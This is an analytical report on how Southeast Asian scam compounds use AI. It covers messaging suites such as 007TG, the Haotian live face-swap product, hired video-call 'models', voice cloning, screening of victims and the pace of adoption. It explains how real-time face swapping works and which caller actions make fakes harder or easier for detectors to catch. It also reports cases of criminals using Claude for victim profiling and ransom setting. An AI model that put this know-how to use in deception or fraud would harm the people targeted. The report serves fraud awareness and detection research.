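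Other details fit criminal customers better. Both companies sold mainly through Telegram. KT took payment through Tron, a cryptocurrency network common among Asian crime groups. It advertised on at least six near-identical websites, and the testimonials there were probably fake, since the same LinkedIn headshots appeared under different names. The 007TG suite included virtual payment cards, temporary phone numbers and tools for running many accounts while hiding that they belonged to one user. Spammers and aggressive marketers want these things too, so the features alone don't prove whom the vendors had in mind. C4ADS says on its website that the marketing operations "likely target criminals", which is closer to what the evidence supports than a heading in the study's summary, where the claim appears without qualification.

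The payment records are stronger evidence, at least about who some of the buyers were. Many cryptocurrency payments remain on a public ledger, so analysts who know that one wallet belongs to a scam network and another to a vendor can see money pass between them. The analytics firm TRM Labs traced payments this way at the journalists' request. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that wallet records connected 007TG to at least four known scam networks between April 2024 and December 2025, and that these networks had received at least $75 million in total.

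So scam networks paid for the software, and this finding doesn't depend on any worker's memory. The $75 million is the four networks' total takings, and nobody knows how much they would have taken without 007TG. The figure is a minimum and covers only the networks that the analysts could identify. The tracing doesn't show what share of 007TG's customers were scammers.

### The vendors' owners and 007TG's closure

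Yam Weng Cheong, a Malaysian, founded 007TG in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, and by late 2025 it had branches in eight countries. Investigators found no company of that name in the business registers they checked. Di Girolamo concludes that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing and digital media company registered in Singapore. Yam or HiSeven had registered websites for both businesses, and a 007TG web address had hosted pages with almost the same text as HiSeven's main site. In July 2025 a page on HiSeven's site advertised the 007TG suite. By October the page required a login and carried a description of a property developer.

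As a registered company, HiSeven could make agreements that would have been difficult for a seller known only from Telegram. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud, which provided it with AI cloud services and listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its online marketplace. HiSeven also named Tencent Cloud as a partner, and 007TG claimed on CloudSeven's website to work with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Di Girolamo does not allege that any of these companies knew about scam customers, and the Associated Press found no evidence that the American technology companies it investigated had done anything illegal. A cloud company that looked up HiSeven would have found a business with offices in Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and no mention of 007TG.

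KT's owners remain unknown. Its advertising names a Singaporean company, KT Technology, that is not in Singapore's company register. The program's properties list Electron Vite, the free tool its makers used to build it, as the developer, and that tool's lead programmer as the copyright holder. These look like default entries, which KT's makers may have forgotten to change or may have kept to avoid leaving their names.

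In December 2025, 007TG announced that it was closing after hackers broke into its servers, which it could not restore. HiSeven began taking down its websites that month. Di Girolamo does not settle on a cause and mentions law enforcement pressure as another possibility. Trading on the public Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, a large guarantee marketplace, effectively stopped at about the same time, though the investigators found no direct link between the two businesses.

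The hacking story is at least plausible. In late 2025, Chinese authorities seized the website of a similar product, Haiwang SCRM, and published logs from the case. According to the logs, the people behind Haiwang had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the service offline by flooding it with traffic. After 007TG closed, the investigators found web pages that still advertised its products but sent visitors to Haiwang's address.

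On 12 December, a site called RoxyBrowser published an article on how people working in overseas markets could choose a safer alternative to 007TG. Other suites offered much the same functions. *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*, a post on the fraud specialist's blog Frank on Fraud, describes one called SuperAI. Its sellers promised translation that makes the user sound like a native speaker, automatic replies based on the chat history, and an assistant for everyday conversation.

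## Face swapping, voice cloning and hired video callers

The software suites work in text, but some targets eventually want to see who is writing to them. Koorimannil, whose records Kinetz obtained, could pass as a 28-year-old woman only until someone asked for a video call.

### Why a chat scam needs a video call

Romance baiting ends with the target sending large sums to someone they have never met, and a video call is the obvious way to check that this person exists. The worker can blame a broken camera or a bad signal, but each excuse makes the target less trusting, and the targets who insist are presumably the careful ones. A call of a minute or two, in which a moving face matches the photos, can convince the target and let the worker return to text messages.

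Gressel and colleagues found that video calls are rare but that compounds prepare for them. The researchers count brief "verification" calls with a swapped face as synthetic media, a category that at least 26 of the 34 insiders they asked about AI mentioned. The category also includes altered voices and AI-generated pictures, so fewer than 26 may have come across a face swap.

Two insiders described how face swapping worked. One belonged to an all-male team that posed as soldiers. When a target wanted a video call, the worker used a particular laptop with an AI program that swapped his face. The soldier looked the same whoever made the call, so the whole team could share one persona and use it on several targets at once. The other insider, who was Vietnamese, sometimes had to pretend to be Chinese or Japanese and used a laptop that slightly altered the face on screen to match.

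### How the software replaces a face

When one of the soldier's targets calls, the worker looks into the laptop's webcam, which takes perhaps 30 pictures a second. In each picture, the software finds his face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, that show the angle of his head and his expression. A neural network then generates the soldier's face at the same angle and with the same expression. The software lays the new face over the worker's and blends the edges. It sends the finished picture to a virtual camera, a program that WhatsApp or Zoom treats as an ordinary webcam, so the calling app never receives the worker's real face.

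*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested two free programs that generate the face in different ways. DeepFaceLive needs a model trained in advance to produce one particular face, and people share models of public figures online. FaceFusion needs no training for each new face, so a single public photo can be enough. It turns one or more photos of the target face into a list of numbers that describes the features, and a general-purpose network uses that list to redraw the face of whoever is in front of the camera.

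A face swap changes only the face, so the worker keeps their own build, hands and, without separate software, voice. Firc and colleagues gave their volunteers only faces of the same sex and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils a swap. The insiders' accounts fit this, since the men played a male soldier and the Vietnamese worker played other East Asians. Koorimannil would probably have been unconvincing as Ella on camera, even with good software.

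### Haotian AI and what its customers pay for

Reporters have looked most closely at a face swap product called Haotian AI, which its makers sell over Telegram. In May 2026, 404 Media's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* described the first test of it by a journalist. The reporter, Joseph Cox, obtained a copy after weeks of messages with the sellers. He then spoke on Microsoft Teams to a man who looks nothing like him but who was using the software on a gaming laptop to appear with Cox's face. The swap kept working when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

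Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the test, adds that on Cox's first video call with the sellers, a technician appeared as the Hong Kong star Andy Lau and a little later as a young woman. Cox paid and sent a selfie, and the sellers had a copy of his face ready the same day, including the stubble and the bags under the eyes. But when the person on camera spread their fingers, the features could warp and an eyeball could suddenly bulge.

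The software costs $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a custom face, and customers pay in cryptocurrency. 404 Media found that Haotian had brought in more than $4 million. Huxiu dates the first of these payments to October 2023 and estimates nearly 2,000 buyers, which is $4 million divided by the yearly fee. But some customers must have renewed or bought custom faces, and prices have changed. An earlier post, Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, gives a range of $1,200 to $9,900. The real number of buyers could therefore be well below 2,000, though the number of users could still be higher, since a whole team can share one laptop.

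404 Media concluded that Haotian is probably based on open-source face swap tools and that its real value is the technical support. According to Huxiu, staff install the software remotely, update it as the models improve and, in parts of Cambodia, visit customers to set it up. They also tell customers to buy a computer with at least an RTX 4080, an expensive gaming graphics card.

Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect* (2024) describes a lab at the hacker conference DEF CON two years earlier, where DeepFaceLive, a free program, swapped the reporter's face for Meghan Markle's in live video in about ten seconds. A security consultant had helped to run the lab. A compound manager has no such consultant, which helps explain why one would pay for face-swapping software when a free program exists. A program that crashes in the middle of a call could also lose a target after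 weeks of work, and $2,000 a year is cheap compared with that loss.

Like the software suites, live face swapping has lawful uses, but Haotian's marketing suggests that its customers were criminals. It advertised in Telegram channels for romance-baiting bosses, using lines such as "how could such a beautiful girl lie, right?" It was also one of thousands of merchants on Huione Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace belonging to a Cambodian group. The US Department of Justice seized the group's money-laundering infrastructure in June 2026. 404 Media linked Haotian to Chinese money laundering networks and found that Haotian demonstrated the tool by impersonating at least one American police department.

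The number of compounds using Haotian is much less certain. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot On Telegram* (2025) says that most romance-baiting call centres do, but does not explain the basis for this claim. Haotian also has competitors, since Huxiu cites a UNODC count of more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to scam groups on Telegram markets in Southeast Asia. Haotian may well be the market leader, but nobody has published a survey that would show it.

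### The people who take the calls

A face swap requires a real person on the call, who must speak the target's language, remember what the persona has said in the chat, and be charming. The typical chat worker is poorly suited to this. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, points out that people forced to work under threat of beatings may not be able to charm anyone on camera.

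Compounds therefore hire real people, known in the trade as "AI models", to specialize in video calls. A chat worker keeps the relationship going by text, and the model appears when the target asks for a call, usually using software that adjusts their face to fit the persona. Recruitment advertisements mention around 100 video calls a day.

That figure can be consistent with the finding by Gressel and colleagues that video calls are rare. The division they mapped in Myanmar had about 260 people doing Hook and Line work. A single model taking 100 calls a day could make one call for each worker every two or three days, which is rare for someone who chats with dozens of people per shift. In a 12-hour day, 100 calls would leave about seven minutes for each, including breaks, so most would have to be short. However, the figure describes what employers asked for, and models may have taken far fewer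 calls.

Some models apply for the work openly. Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that investigates trafficking, found a pitch from a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel. She said she spoke four languages and had a year's experience, and she wanted $7,000 a month. *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, describes how the blogger was scrolling through similar videos when he recognised "Remina", the face of an attempt to defraud his mother two months earlier. He had traced that scam to a compound in Cambodia. Remina had since finished a one-year contract and was looking for her next job in a channel where hundreds of men and women advertised themselves.

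A one-year contract and a salary demand suggest that models have much more freedom than the chat workers, but not every model is necessarily there by choice. Some employers take the models' passports, and one trafficking victim told WIRED it was hard to know who was working voluntarily.

Other models use no face swap. They don't need one if the persona's photos show them from the start. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes a Telegram service that rents out real women as "substitute video models" to scammers working alone, and reports that models with real or altered faces have asked for up to $6,000 a month. An advertisement in Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* offers "pure European real-life models" for video and voice calls and identity checks, and also for in-person meetings, which software cannot replace.

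The demand for real faces suggests that some scammers don't find a swap good enough, or don't want to deal with the equipment. That demand may not last. Huxiu describes newer video models that need only a photo to produce a complete character who looks at the caller, talks and reacts, with nobody in front of a camera. Such systems exist, but Huxiu gives no example of a compound using one on a victim.

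### Cloned voices

Voice cloning copies a particular person's voice from a recording. The software can read out typed text in that voice or, in some versions, change a speaker's voice as they talk. Voice cloning appears much less often than face swapping in accounts of scam compounds.

In the best-known voice fraud, a scammer imitates somebody the victim loves. Saleem (2026) reports in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000* that the scammer needs a five-second recording to do this. Voice cloning is less useful for romance baiting, because the target has never heard the persona's voice. The voice only has to suit the persona's age and sex and stay the same from call to call, and a hired model can do that without software by using her own voice. A male worker sending voice messages as a woman would have more reason to use a voice changer, as would a company that impersonates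 real officials.

Scammers elsewhere sometimes imitate a real person without matching the voice. Agence France-Presse's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes a Filipino domestic worker who believed she was in a relationship with the crown prince of Dubai. In a recording of one WhatsApp video call, the prince's face flickered and his lips matched the words, but the voice was not his. Researchers have traced some of these prince scams to crime syndicates in Nigeria. Beltran's *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped take $3.8 million from a stranger. Neither case is evidence about the compounds.

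The limited evidence of voice cloning in the compounds mostly concerns the sale of tools. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* reports that sellers on Huione Guarantee advertised voice-changing as well as face-changing tools. Fortune (2026) reports that UNODC lists real-time deepfake videos and voice calls among the tools of the region's criminal networks. According to the analytics company Crystal Intelligence, the FBI's Norfolk office confirmed in February 2026 that criminals use AI-generated voice messages to make their schemes more believable, but that statement covers criminals in general. Gressel and colleagues discuss face and voice swapping under a single heading, but both insiders they quote there talk only about faces. Some compounds probably do clone or alter voices, since the tools are on sale and easy to use, but nobody has shown that the practice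 is common.

### How well people and software spot a live fake

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. In August 2026, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, had hundreds of security professionals at DEF CON judge whether voices, faces and videos were real. Khambholia, a researcher at the company, reports an average score below 50%, although the players knew that half of the items were fake. If the score is the share of correct answers, they did no better than guessing. The company profits from this conclusion and may have picked difficult examples. But its players were looking for fakes, whereas somebody like Maria is less likely to suspect a person she loves.

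The usual advice is to ask the caller to do something the software can't handle. Hong Kong police told people to have the caller wave a hand in front of their face, and Malwarebytes suggests also asking them to turn sideways and touch their nose. But Haotian advertises that its customers can cover and pinch their faces "without any flaws".

Firc and colleagues tested this kind of advice using a detection program instead of a human viewer. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with a face swapped in by DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. An existing detector that had not been trained on either program scored the video for signs of forgery.

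The researchers measured how often the detector would give a fake a higher score than a genuine video if someone picked one of each at random. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. When the volunteers held still, the result was 0.878. Averaged over all the actions in a session, it rose to 0.988. The actions were not equally useful, however:

| What the person did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
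|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face, the action closest to the police's advice, made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did. This is probably because of a setting that detects a hand in front of the face and leaves it out of the swap, which stops the fake face from smearing across the fingers. The researchers never ran FaceFusion with the setting off, so they can't be sure. The test had only six volunteers, and the difference between covering the face and holding still was the only one in the table that chance could not easily explain. Asking a caller to turn their head looks better than asking them to cover their face, but the evidence for that is weak.

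The result does fit what reporters saw of Haotian, whose fake faces held up when the person on camera covered their nose or stroked their chin. Spread fingers still caused trouble, perhaps because it is harder for software to cut around several thin shapes with bits of face between them. Tests that work now may stop working when the software is updated.

Face swapping also slowed responses. Volunteers typically took 3.1 seconds to pass the system's check with their own faces, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. A computer can measure a half-second delay, but a target on a call to another continent would attribute it to the connection.

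Results for other detectors are less encouraging or harder to interpret. Huxiu states that Xception, a detection model with a reported accuracy of 89.1%, classified nearly all of Haotian's videos as real, but doesn't describe the test. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) evaluated widely used commercial detectors on real-world political deepfakes. It found that even deciding what counts as authentic is complicated, because a genuine news programme may show a fake clip. Scam calls raise a different problem, because a detector would have to produce a result during the call.

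False alarms would also be a serious obstacle. Firc and colleagues' full system, which combined the detector with a check that each action was completed, missed only 2 of the 72 fakes but rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. A bank can ask a rejected customer to try again or come to a branch. If WhatsApp ran the same check on everyone's calls, it would wrongly flag huge numbers of people, because hardly any calls involve a swapped face.

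Banks have a reason to keep testing, because in April 2026 Haotian began selling a service meant to get its customers past banks' face checks. For ordinary calls, the deepfake researcher Lyu expects human judgement to matter less and less, and puts more hope in forensic software and in cryptographic signatures that show where a recording came from. Until calling apps offer such tools, targets have to do the checking themselves. Someone in love has to ask their partner to prove they are real, and the partner can act hurt or drop the call, whereas a bank can refuse anyone who won't turn their head.

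## Finding and ranking victims

By the time a target asks for a video call, the company has already decided that this person is worth the effort. It seems to make that decision mostly with purchased lists, simple software and the team's judgement. AI clearly helps compounds write to more people, but there is little evidence that it chooses them. News reports often seem to credit AI with the choice. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), which draws on senior Interpol officials, describes criminals using cheap AI tools to "target bigger pools of potential victims at high speed", where "target" could mean either writing to people or choosing them.

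### From a phone number to a reply

Bosses often buy phone numbers from data brokers, but software can also generate them. EchoData, a number-screening tool in the 007TG suite, could produce random phone numbers for more than 200 countries and territories. Mobile numbers have a set length and known prefixes, so generating them requires neither AI nor any knowledge of the victims. Other companies first choose what kind of person to target. Okindo's company chose estate agents, so he searched property websites for them.

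Most random phone numbers are useless to scammers because nobody owns them or the owner doesn't use the right app. EchoData therefore also screened numbers, mainly for WhatsApp and Telegram, and could exchange data with other 007TG products. Di Girolamo describes the tool from the vendor's marketing and did not examine its code, so it is unknown how the screening worked.

Ordinary automation would have been enough to find potential victims. Messaging apps have a feature called contact discovery, which shows users who in their address book has an account. Before ChatGPT came out, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues showed that outsiders could abuse this feature. With very few resources, they checked 10% of all US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and every one on Signal.

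Some screening tools use AI, though not the generative kind. KKData, a commercial service, checks whether numbers are valid and recently active. It then uses image classification, which sorts pictures into categories, to guess each owner's gender and age from profile photos. A scam company could use these guesses to send "Ella" only to men. KKData promotes the feature for targeted marketing, and compounds are not known to use it.

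The company then contacts potential victims. "We used bots to send greetings," one insider told Gressel and colleagues, adding that real people took over when somebody replied. Generative AI plays a small part at this stage. Some companies have had chatbots write many versions of the "wrong number" message, which changes the wording but doesn't affect who receives it.

Recipients do much of the selection themselves by ignoring the message, as most of Koorimannil's 50,000 recipients must have done. OpenAI says scammers start by scattering content across messaging services. The advertisements for the fake dating service for Indonesian men reached a chosen group, but the men who clicked on them selected themselves.

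Koorimannil's records also show some of the people on the list. Besides an engineer in Russia, Associated Press mentions a student in Indonesia, a security guard in Poland and a building painter in Germany. The reporters may have chosen these examples for variety, but a system that selected people for their wealth would be unlikely to have started with a student and a security guard.

### What the team looks for

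Workers pass the facts they collect in the first few conversations to their team. A Malaysian survivor from Myawaddy told Gressel and colleagues that the team then decided whether to continue and labelled the target accordingly.

The researchers found that companies screen targets for ability to pay and susceptibility to manipulation. Scammers infer ability to pay from a target's occupation, lifestyle and assets. Signs of susceptibility include loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Companies drop people who have little money, have persistent doubts, seldom reply or never warm to the persona. The screening continues into the early part of the Line stage, so a target can pass the first check and still be dropped a week later.

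Workers get much of this information from ordinary small talk. A man who mentions his golf club gives the worker a clue to his income. His answer to a friendly question about his daily schedule shows when he is likely to be alone. The playbook that Gressel and colleagues analysed tells workers to learn the target's routine and write when the person is most vulnerable.

These criteria describe how teams judge people rather than giving a formula for scoring them. Gressel and colleagues cite an earlier study of fraud susceptibility when they present the criteria, so it isn't clear how much of the two-part division comes from the companies themselves. Teams also seem to apply the criteria loosely. The victim who refused to invest for a long time had the kind of persistent doubts that should have ended the conversation, but the scammer kept going, presumably because someone with savings can be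 worth the extra time even if they are sceptical.

The worker at the keyboard knows the target best, but someone who faces a beating for missing a quota may well describe a doubtful prospect as promising. That could be partly why the team makes the decision.

### How workers share a target

Screening saves little time if the next worker has to start again with the same target. SCRM Champion, 007TG's messaging product, was meant to prevent this with lead records, the files that sales departments keep on possible customers. It was supposed to let workers share leads and check for earlier contact, and to log new conversations and friend requests on every connected platform, whether the worker or the target started them.

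Suppose a dentist in Madrid ignores one worker's message in March and answers another's in May. If the workers share records, the second can see the March attempt and add what the dentist says about her job, her savings and her doubts. When she agrees to invest, the senior operator who takes over can read all of it before writing to her. Without shared records, the second worker wouldn't know about the first attempt, and a third might start courting her under a different name the same week.

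Looking up a phone number in a shared database is ordinary automation. Di Girolamo writes that the lead system appears to run on AI, because the vendor advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. That is weak evidence, since a simple rule that sends everyone marked "ready" to another team would also be automatic.

Another product in the suite, iMX System, advertised permanent transfers of data from banned WhatsApp accounts. If that worked, the company would lose a persona's account to a ban but still know who was worth pursuing. A Chinese survivor from Sihanoukville told Gressel and colleagues that workers also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps because the scammers' own dating accounts would soon change. The workers presented this as a way to show they were serious about the relationship.

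Lead records were not unique to 007TG. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference by Eric Huber, who tracks criminal groups for TD Bank. One of the products he showed from Southeast Asian compounds recorded which stage of the fraud each victim had reached. It also set workers a daily quota of people to contact, and those who missed it were punished.

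### Profiles from stolen data

The clearest published case of a criminal using a language model to profile victims comes from outside the compounds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude, the company's model, to analyse stealer logs, which are files of passwords, browsing records and other data that malware copies from an infected computer. The criminal connected Claude to the files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to outside data and programs.

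The system sorted the websites each victim had visited by type, such as social media or games. It counted the visits to each site, used the counts to rank the person's interests and built a profile of their behaviour online. An ordinary program could count the visits, but a language model is more useful for working out what an unfamiliar website is for and turning a long list of sites into a readable description.

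Anthropic says the case went beyond extracting data to "victim prioritization", but the techniques it lists rank each person's interests, not the people. Somebody could later use the profiles to rank people, but Anthropic does not describe a fraud in which that happened. The criminal demonstrated the system on a Russian-speaking hacking forum, and nothing in the case connects it to a scam compound.

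A compound could use such profiles to pick targets before its workers spend any time on them. Visits to a brokerage and a dating site would suggest that someone has money and is looking for a partner, which a list of phone numbers would not reveal.

Another case in the same report shows a model estimating ability to pay. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and running tasks on a computer, to steal data from organisations and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude scanned thousands of network entry points for weak security to find targets. It assessed the victims' finances only after the break-ins, when it analysed their stolen financial records to work out suitable ransoms. The ransoms demanded ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

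This case has no reported link to a compound either, but it shows that models could rank victims by mid-2025. Anthropic (2026) has since reported that AI has improved every layer of hacking operations, including reconnaissance and data processing. If compounds aren't using models to rank victims, it's probably not because the models can't.

### Evidence from inside the compounds

The best 2026 evidence of profiling in compounds concerns what workers say to victims, not how victims are chosen. Huber demonstrated an app called Editone, in which a worker loads a victim's profile and the invented persona to make the suggested replies more convincing. By then the company has already found the victim and collected the information in the profile. Huber stressed that the tools help workers write the most effective response and do not automate the scam.

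In 2025, Anthropic investigated a Telegram bot with a similar purpose and more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot's messages and linked channels were mainly in Chinese, but Anthropic did not trace it to a compound. The bot offered Claude as a "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies, other models for improving profile pictures, and language support for targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. One user asked it to compliment a potential victim. Anthropic does not list choosing victims among the bot's functions.

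OpenAI found that the network around Poipet used AI for a wide range of tasks, including researching dating profiles so that its fake personas would look right. It reported no ranking of victims. The closest example in OpenAI's cases is the "kill" value, an estimate in another Cambodian network's daily reports, but a worker or supervisor may have supplied it rather than the AI. The estimate also covered only people the scammers were already working on, so they could use it to decide how hard to press them but not whom to approach first.

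A manager could use SCRM Champion's sentiment analysis to decide which targets to drop, as well as to assess workers, though no insider has described a manager doing so.

Gressel and colleagues' summary of how compounds use AI doesn't mention profiling or ranking. That counts against the claim that AI chooses the victims, but not conclusively, because the summary gives only examples and a chat worker might never learn how the office had sorted the numbers on the screen. A company could also run a downloaded model on purchased data without any AI provider seeing it. The claim remains unproven, and the people who have described how a team decides whether to continue do not mention AI.

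### What a better ranking would be worth

Companies have good reason to want better rankings, because every hour a worker spends on someone who will never pay is wasted. The following example shows how much better rankings could matter, using only assumed numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose 100 people have replied to a team's opening messages. Ten of them would pay $20,000 each, and the other 90 would pay nothing. Courting one person takes ten hours, and the team has 100 hours, so it can court only ten people. If it picks them at random, it will find one payer on average. A good ranking might put three payers among the ten.

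| Assumed conditions | Income with random choice | Income with a good ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 worker hours, enough to court 10 people | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Chat is nearly free, so the team courts all 100 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

When hours are scarce, the ranking triples the team's income. The 90 people the team drops still include seven who would have paid, so the 90 were worth about $1,560 each on average. The team dropped them only for lack of time. If software could court each person for a few dollars, the company would earn more by pursuing everyone, and the order would hardly matter. Compounds have not reached that point. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the API.

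Even if AI chat cost nothing, a scam company might want to leave some people out, because messaging everyone would reach more people who recognise the scam and report the account. Senior operators' time would also still be limited if they handled the payments themselves.

Suppose they can take on only five of the ten payers, and that five would pay $35,000 each and the others $5,000 each, which keeps the average at $20,000. Choosing five at random would bring in $100,000 on average, while choosing the richest five would bring in $175,000. The company would have less need to guess in advance who was lonely or trusting, because the automated courtship would reveal that at almost no cost, but it would still need to know who had the most money.

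## How quickly the compounds adopted generative AI

Scammers were quick to start using chatbots but have been slow to automate the work with them. Some were sending chatbot text to targets within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and perhaps within weeks. After about two years, every insider researchers asked about AI was using it daily. Yet in late 2026, four years after the release, a person still handles the chats in most of the scams that investigators describe.

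### From ChatGPT's release to semi-automated scams

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The earliest reported use in a compound is by the Burmese romance specialist who courted dozens of targets at once with AI-written poems, and whose anonymous account appears in the Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal. He had to work as a scammer in 2022, and he said ChatGPT's release that year transformed his job. If he began using it before the year ended, he did so within about a month of its release. But Reuters published his account in September 2025, almost three years later, and he could easily be wrong by a few months about when he started.

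The first written trace of the compounds using generative AI is a WhatsApp message from 2023. A scammer met a man on Tandem, a language-learning app, and persuaded him to move to WhatsApp. The scammer claimed to be from New York but mostly wrote awkward English, then sent a long, fluent message that thanked the man for his kind words and included the words "As a language model of 'me' I don't have feelings or emotions". The man grew suspicious and sent a screenshot to Sophos, a British cybersecurity company, which published it in *Sha zhu pan scam uses AI chat tool*. *Sha zhu pan* is the Chinese name for pig butchering.

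Sophos thinks somebody edited the text before sending it. That person left in the one sentence that showed a chatbot had written it, presumably because they couldn't read English well. They probably also pasted the man's message into the chatbot without telling it to play a character. Users of the Cambodian accounts that OpenAI later banned gave the model a whole biography of the woman it was to imitate, so scammers seem to have become better at writing prompts by then.

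Sophos announced the finding in an August 2023 press release, *CryptoRom Scammers Add AI Chat Tool, Like ChatGPT, and Fake Hacks* (2023). The company wrote that it had seen scammers refine their methods since May, and it listed the chatbot among the changes. It also listed a new trick of telling victims that hackers had got into their accounts, so the May date may not apply to the chatbot, and August is the safer date. Sophos did not establish where the scammer worked, though it described such chat workers as low-level members of larger organisations who sometimes have no choice about the job.

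Paid face swapping appeared at about the same time. Huxiu dates the first known payments to Haotian AI to October 2023, though other sellers may have started earlier. In February 2024, *'Fake love' crypto scammers ensnare US victims* (Chopra and Goldhamer, 2024) described how Shreya Datta, a technology worker in Philadelphia, lost $450,000 to a supposed wine trader in a scam that included deepfake videos. The courtship had gone on for months, so it probably began in 2023 at the latest.

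Gressel and colleagues write that language models became the compounds' central tool for producing text in 2024. The advertisement for an engineer to build ChatGPT into SCRM Champion dates from the same year, and the AI Incident Database dates scam networks' first known payments to 007TG to about April. But 007TG sold many other things, so those buyers may have wanted phone numbers rather than AI.

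By the end of the year, a new compound could be using ChatGPT almost as soon as it opened. OpenAI banned the network that courted golfers, then shared its findings with Meta, which traced the activity to a "newly stood up" compound in Cambodia.

The fake dating service for Indonesian men, from February 2026, is the first published case of a Cambodian network mixing manual and automated chat. OpenAI banned an API customer along with the ChatGPT accounts. The scammers had asked ChatGPT how to connect OpenAI's API to their own systems, so they had used it to help automate part of their work.

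Other operations changed less. The network around Poipet, which OpenAI described in July 2026, was still using ChatGPT much as the golf network had. People were still taking video calls, too. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an advertisement posted on Telegram in late October 2026, three years after the first known payments to Haotian. It offered a modelling job in Pakistan, with a shift from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. and pay of $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The recruiter also wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories". Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of scam job advertisements, says these features are typical of advertisements for romance scam video calls.

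### Three lags

Few of these events have exact dates, so the time between them can only be a range.

| Lag | Range | Earliest and latest start | Earliest and latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release to first use | A few weeks to 8 months | 30 November 2022 | December 2022 (the Burmese worker's memory) to August 2023 (the WhatsApp screenshot) |
| First use to routine use | 5 to 24 months | December 2022 to August 2023 | January to December 2024 (the insider interviews) |
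| Routine use to purpose-built software | None to 23 months | January to December 2024 | 2024 (the vendor's job advertisement) to December 2025 (the end of the C4ADS investigation) |

The lower figure for first use depends on one man's memory. The upper figure is better supported and, if anything, too long. Sophos heard about the chatbot only because a worker failed to delete a sentence that the chatbot had obviously written, and more careful scammers could already have been using one unnoticed for months.

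"Routine" has the same meaning here as in the insider interviews. The lag between first and routine use could be as short as August 2023 to the very start of 2024 or as long as December 2022 to the end of 2024, but neither extreme is likely. When the interviews about AI began in the second half of 2024, insiders were already describing a standard procedure that came with training, so companies had presumably adopted it some months before. A lag of 12 to 18 months seems most plausible.

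Purpose-built AI software may have appeared as soon as chatbot use became routine. 007TG was apparently planning its AI features that same year, and another vendor may have been earlier. Frank on Fraud describes Hello GPT, a program sold over Telegram and advertised as able to take over a scammer's conversations in 398 languages. The advertisements mentioned GPT 4.0, so they can't predate OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If they appeared soon after that, the software was on sale before most workers used chatbots routinely.

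The upper figure comes from Di Girolamo, whose investigation for C4ADS was almost finished in December 2025. Scammers had told the investigators about the software, so it was in use by then. They probably started using it much earlier, since the investigators needed time to find the vendors and take the programs apart.

Vendors could move quickly because they were already in the business. 007TG dates from 2017, and a company that sells software for messaging on many platforms can add a translation model without redesigning the product or finding new customers.

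### What sped adoption up and what slowed it down

The simplest reason the compounds adopted generative AI so quickly was its price. Many of the workers around Okindo used the free version of ChatGPT. A company could have one worker try it in a browser and would lose no money if it didn't help.

ChatGPT is also easy to use. Workers still had to learn how their company used it, but compounds already trained new workers, so adding a lesson on chatbots would have taken very little extra effort.

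Quotas gave workers their own reason to experiment. Sean Gallagher, a researcher at Sophos, said in 2023 that one of the scammers' main problems was keeping up a convincing romantic conversation in a language they didn't speak well. Workers who faced a beating for missing a target had a strong reason to try anything that might help with this. Okindo said his bosses had workers pound on drums to celebrate a big win, so everyone in the room would have known whose methods were working. ChatGPT may have spread from desk to desk this way before managers made it official, but the insiders describe only the later stage, when it was already company procedure.

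Competition between vendors probably mattered more once compounds were in the habit of using AI tools. Hello GPT advertised far more languages than KT. Haotian published a grid comparing its face swaps with those of free programs, according to Frank on Fraud. Di Girolamo argues that scam centres use AI to keep up with one another, which encourages software developers to improve their products for them. His argument is reasonable, but he infers it from the existence of the tools and competition in the industry, without a count of how many compounds bought the tools.

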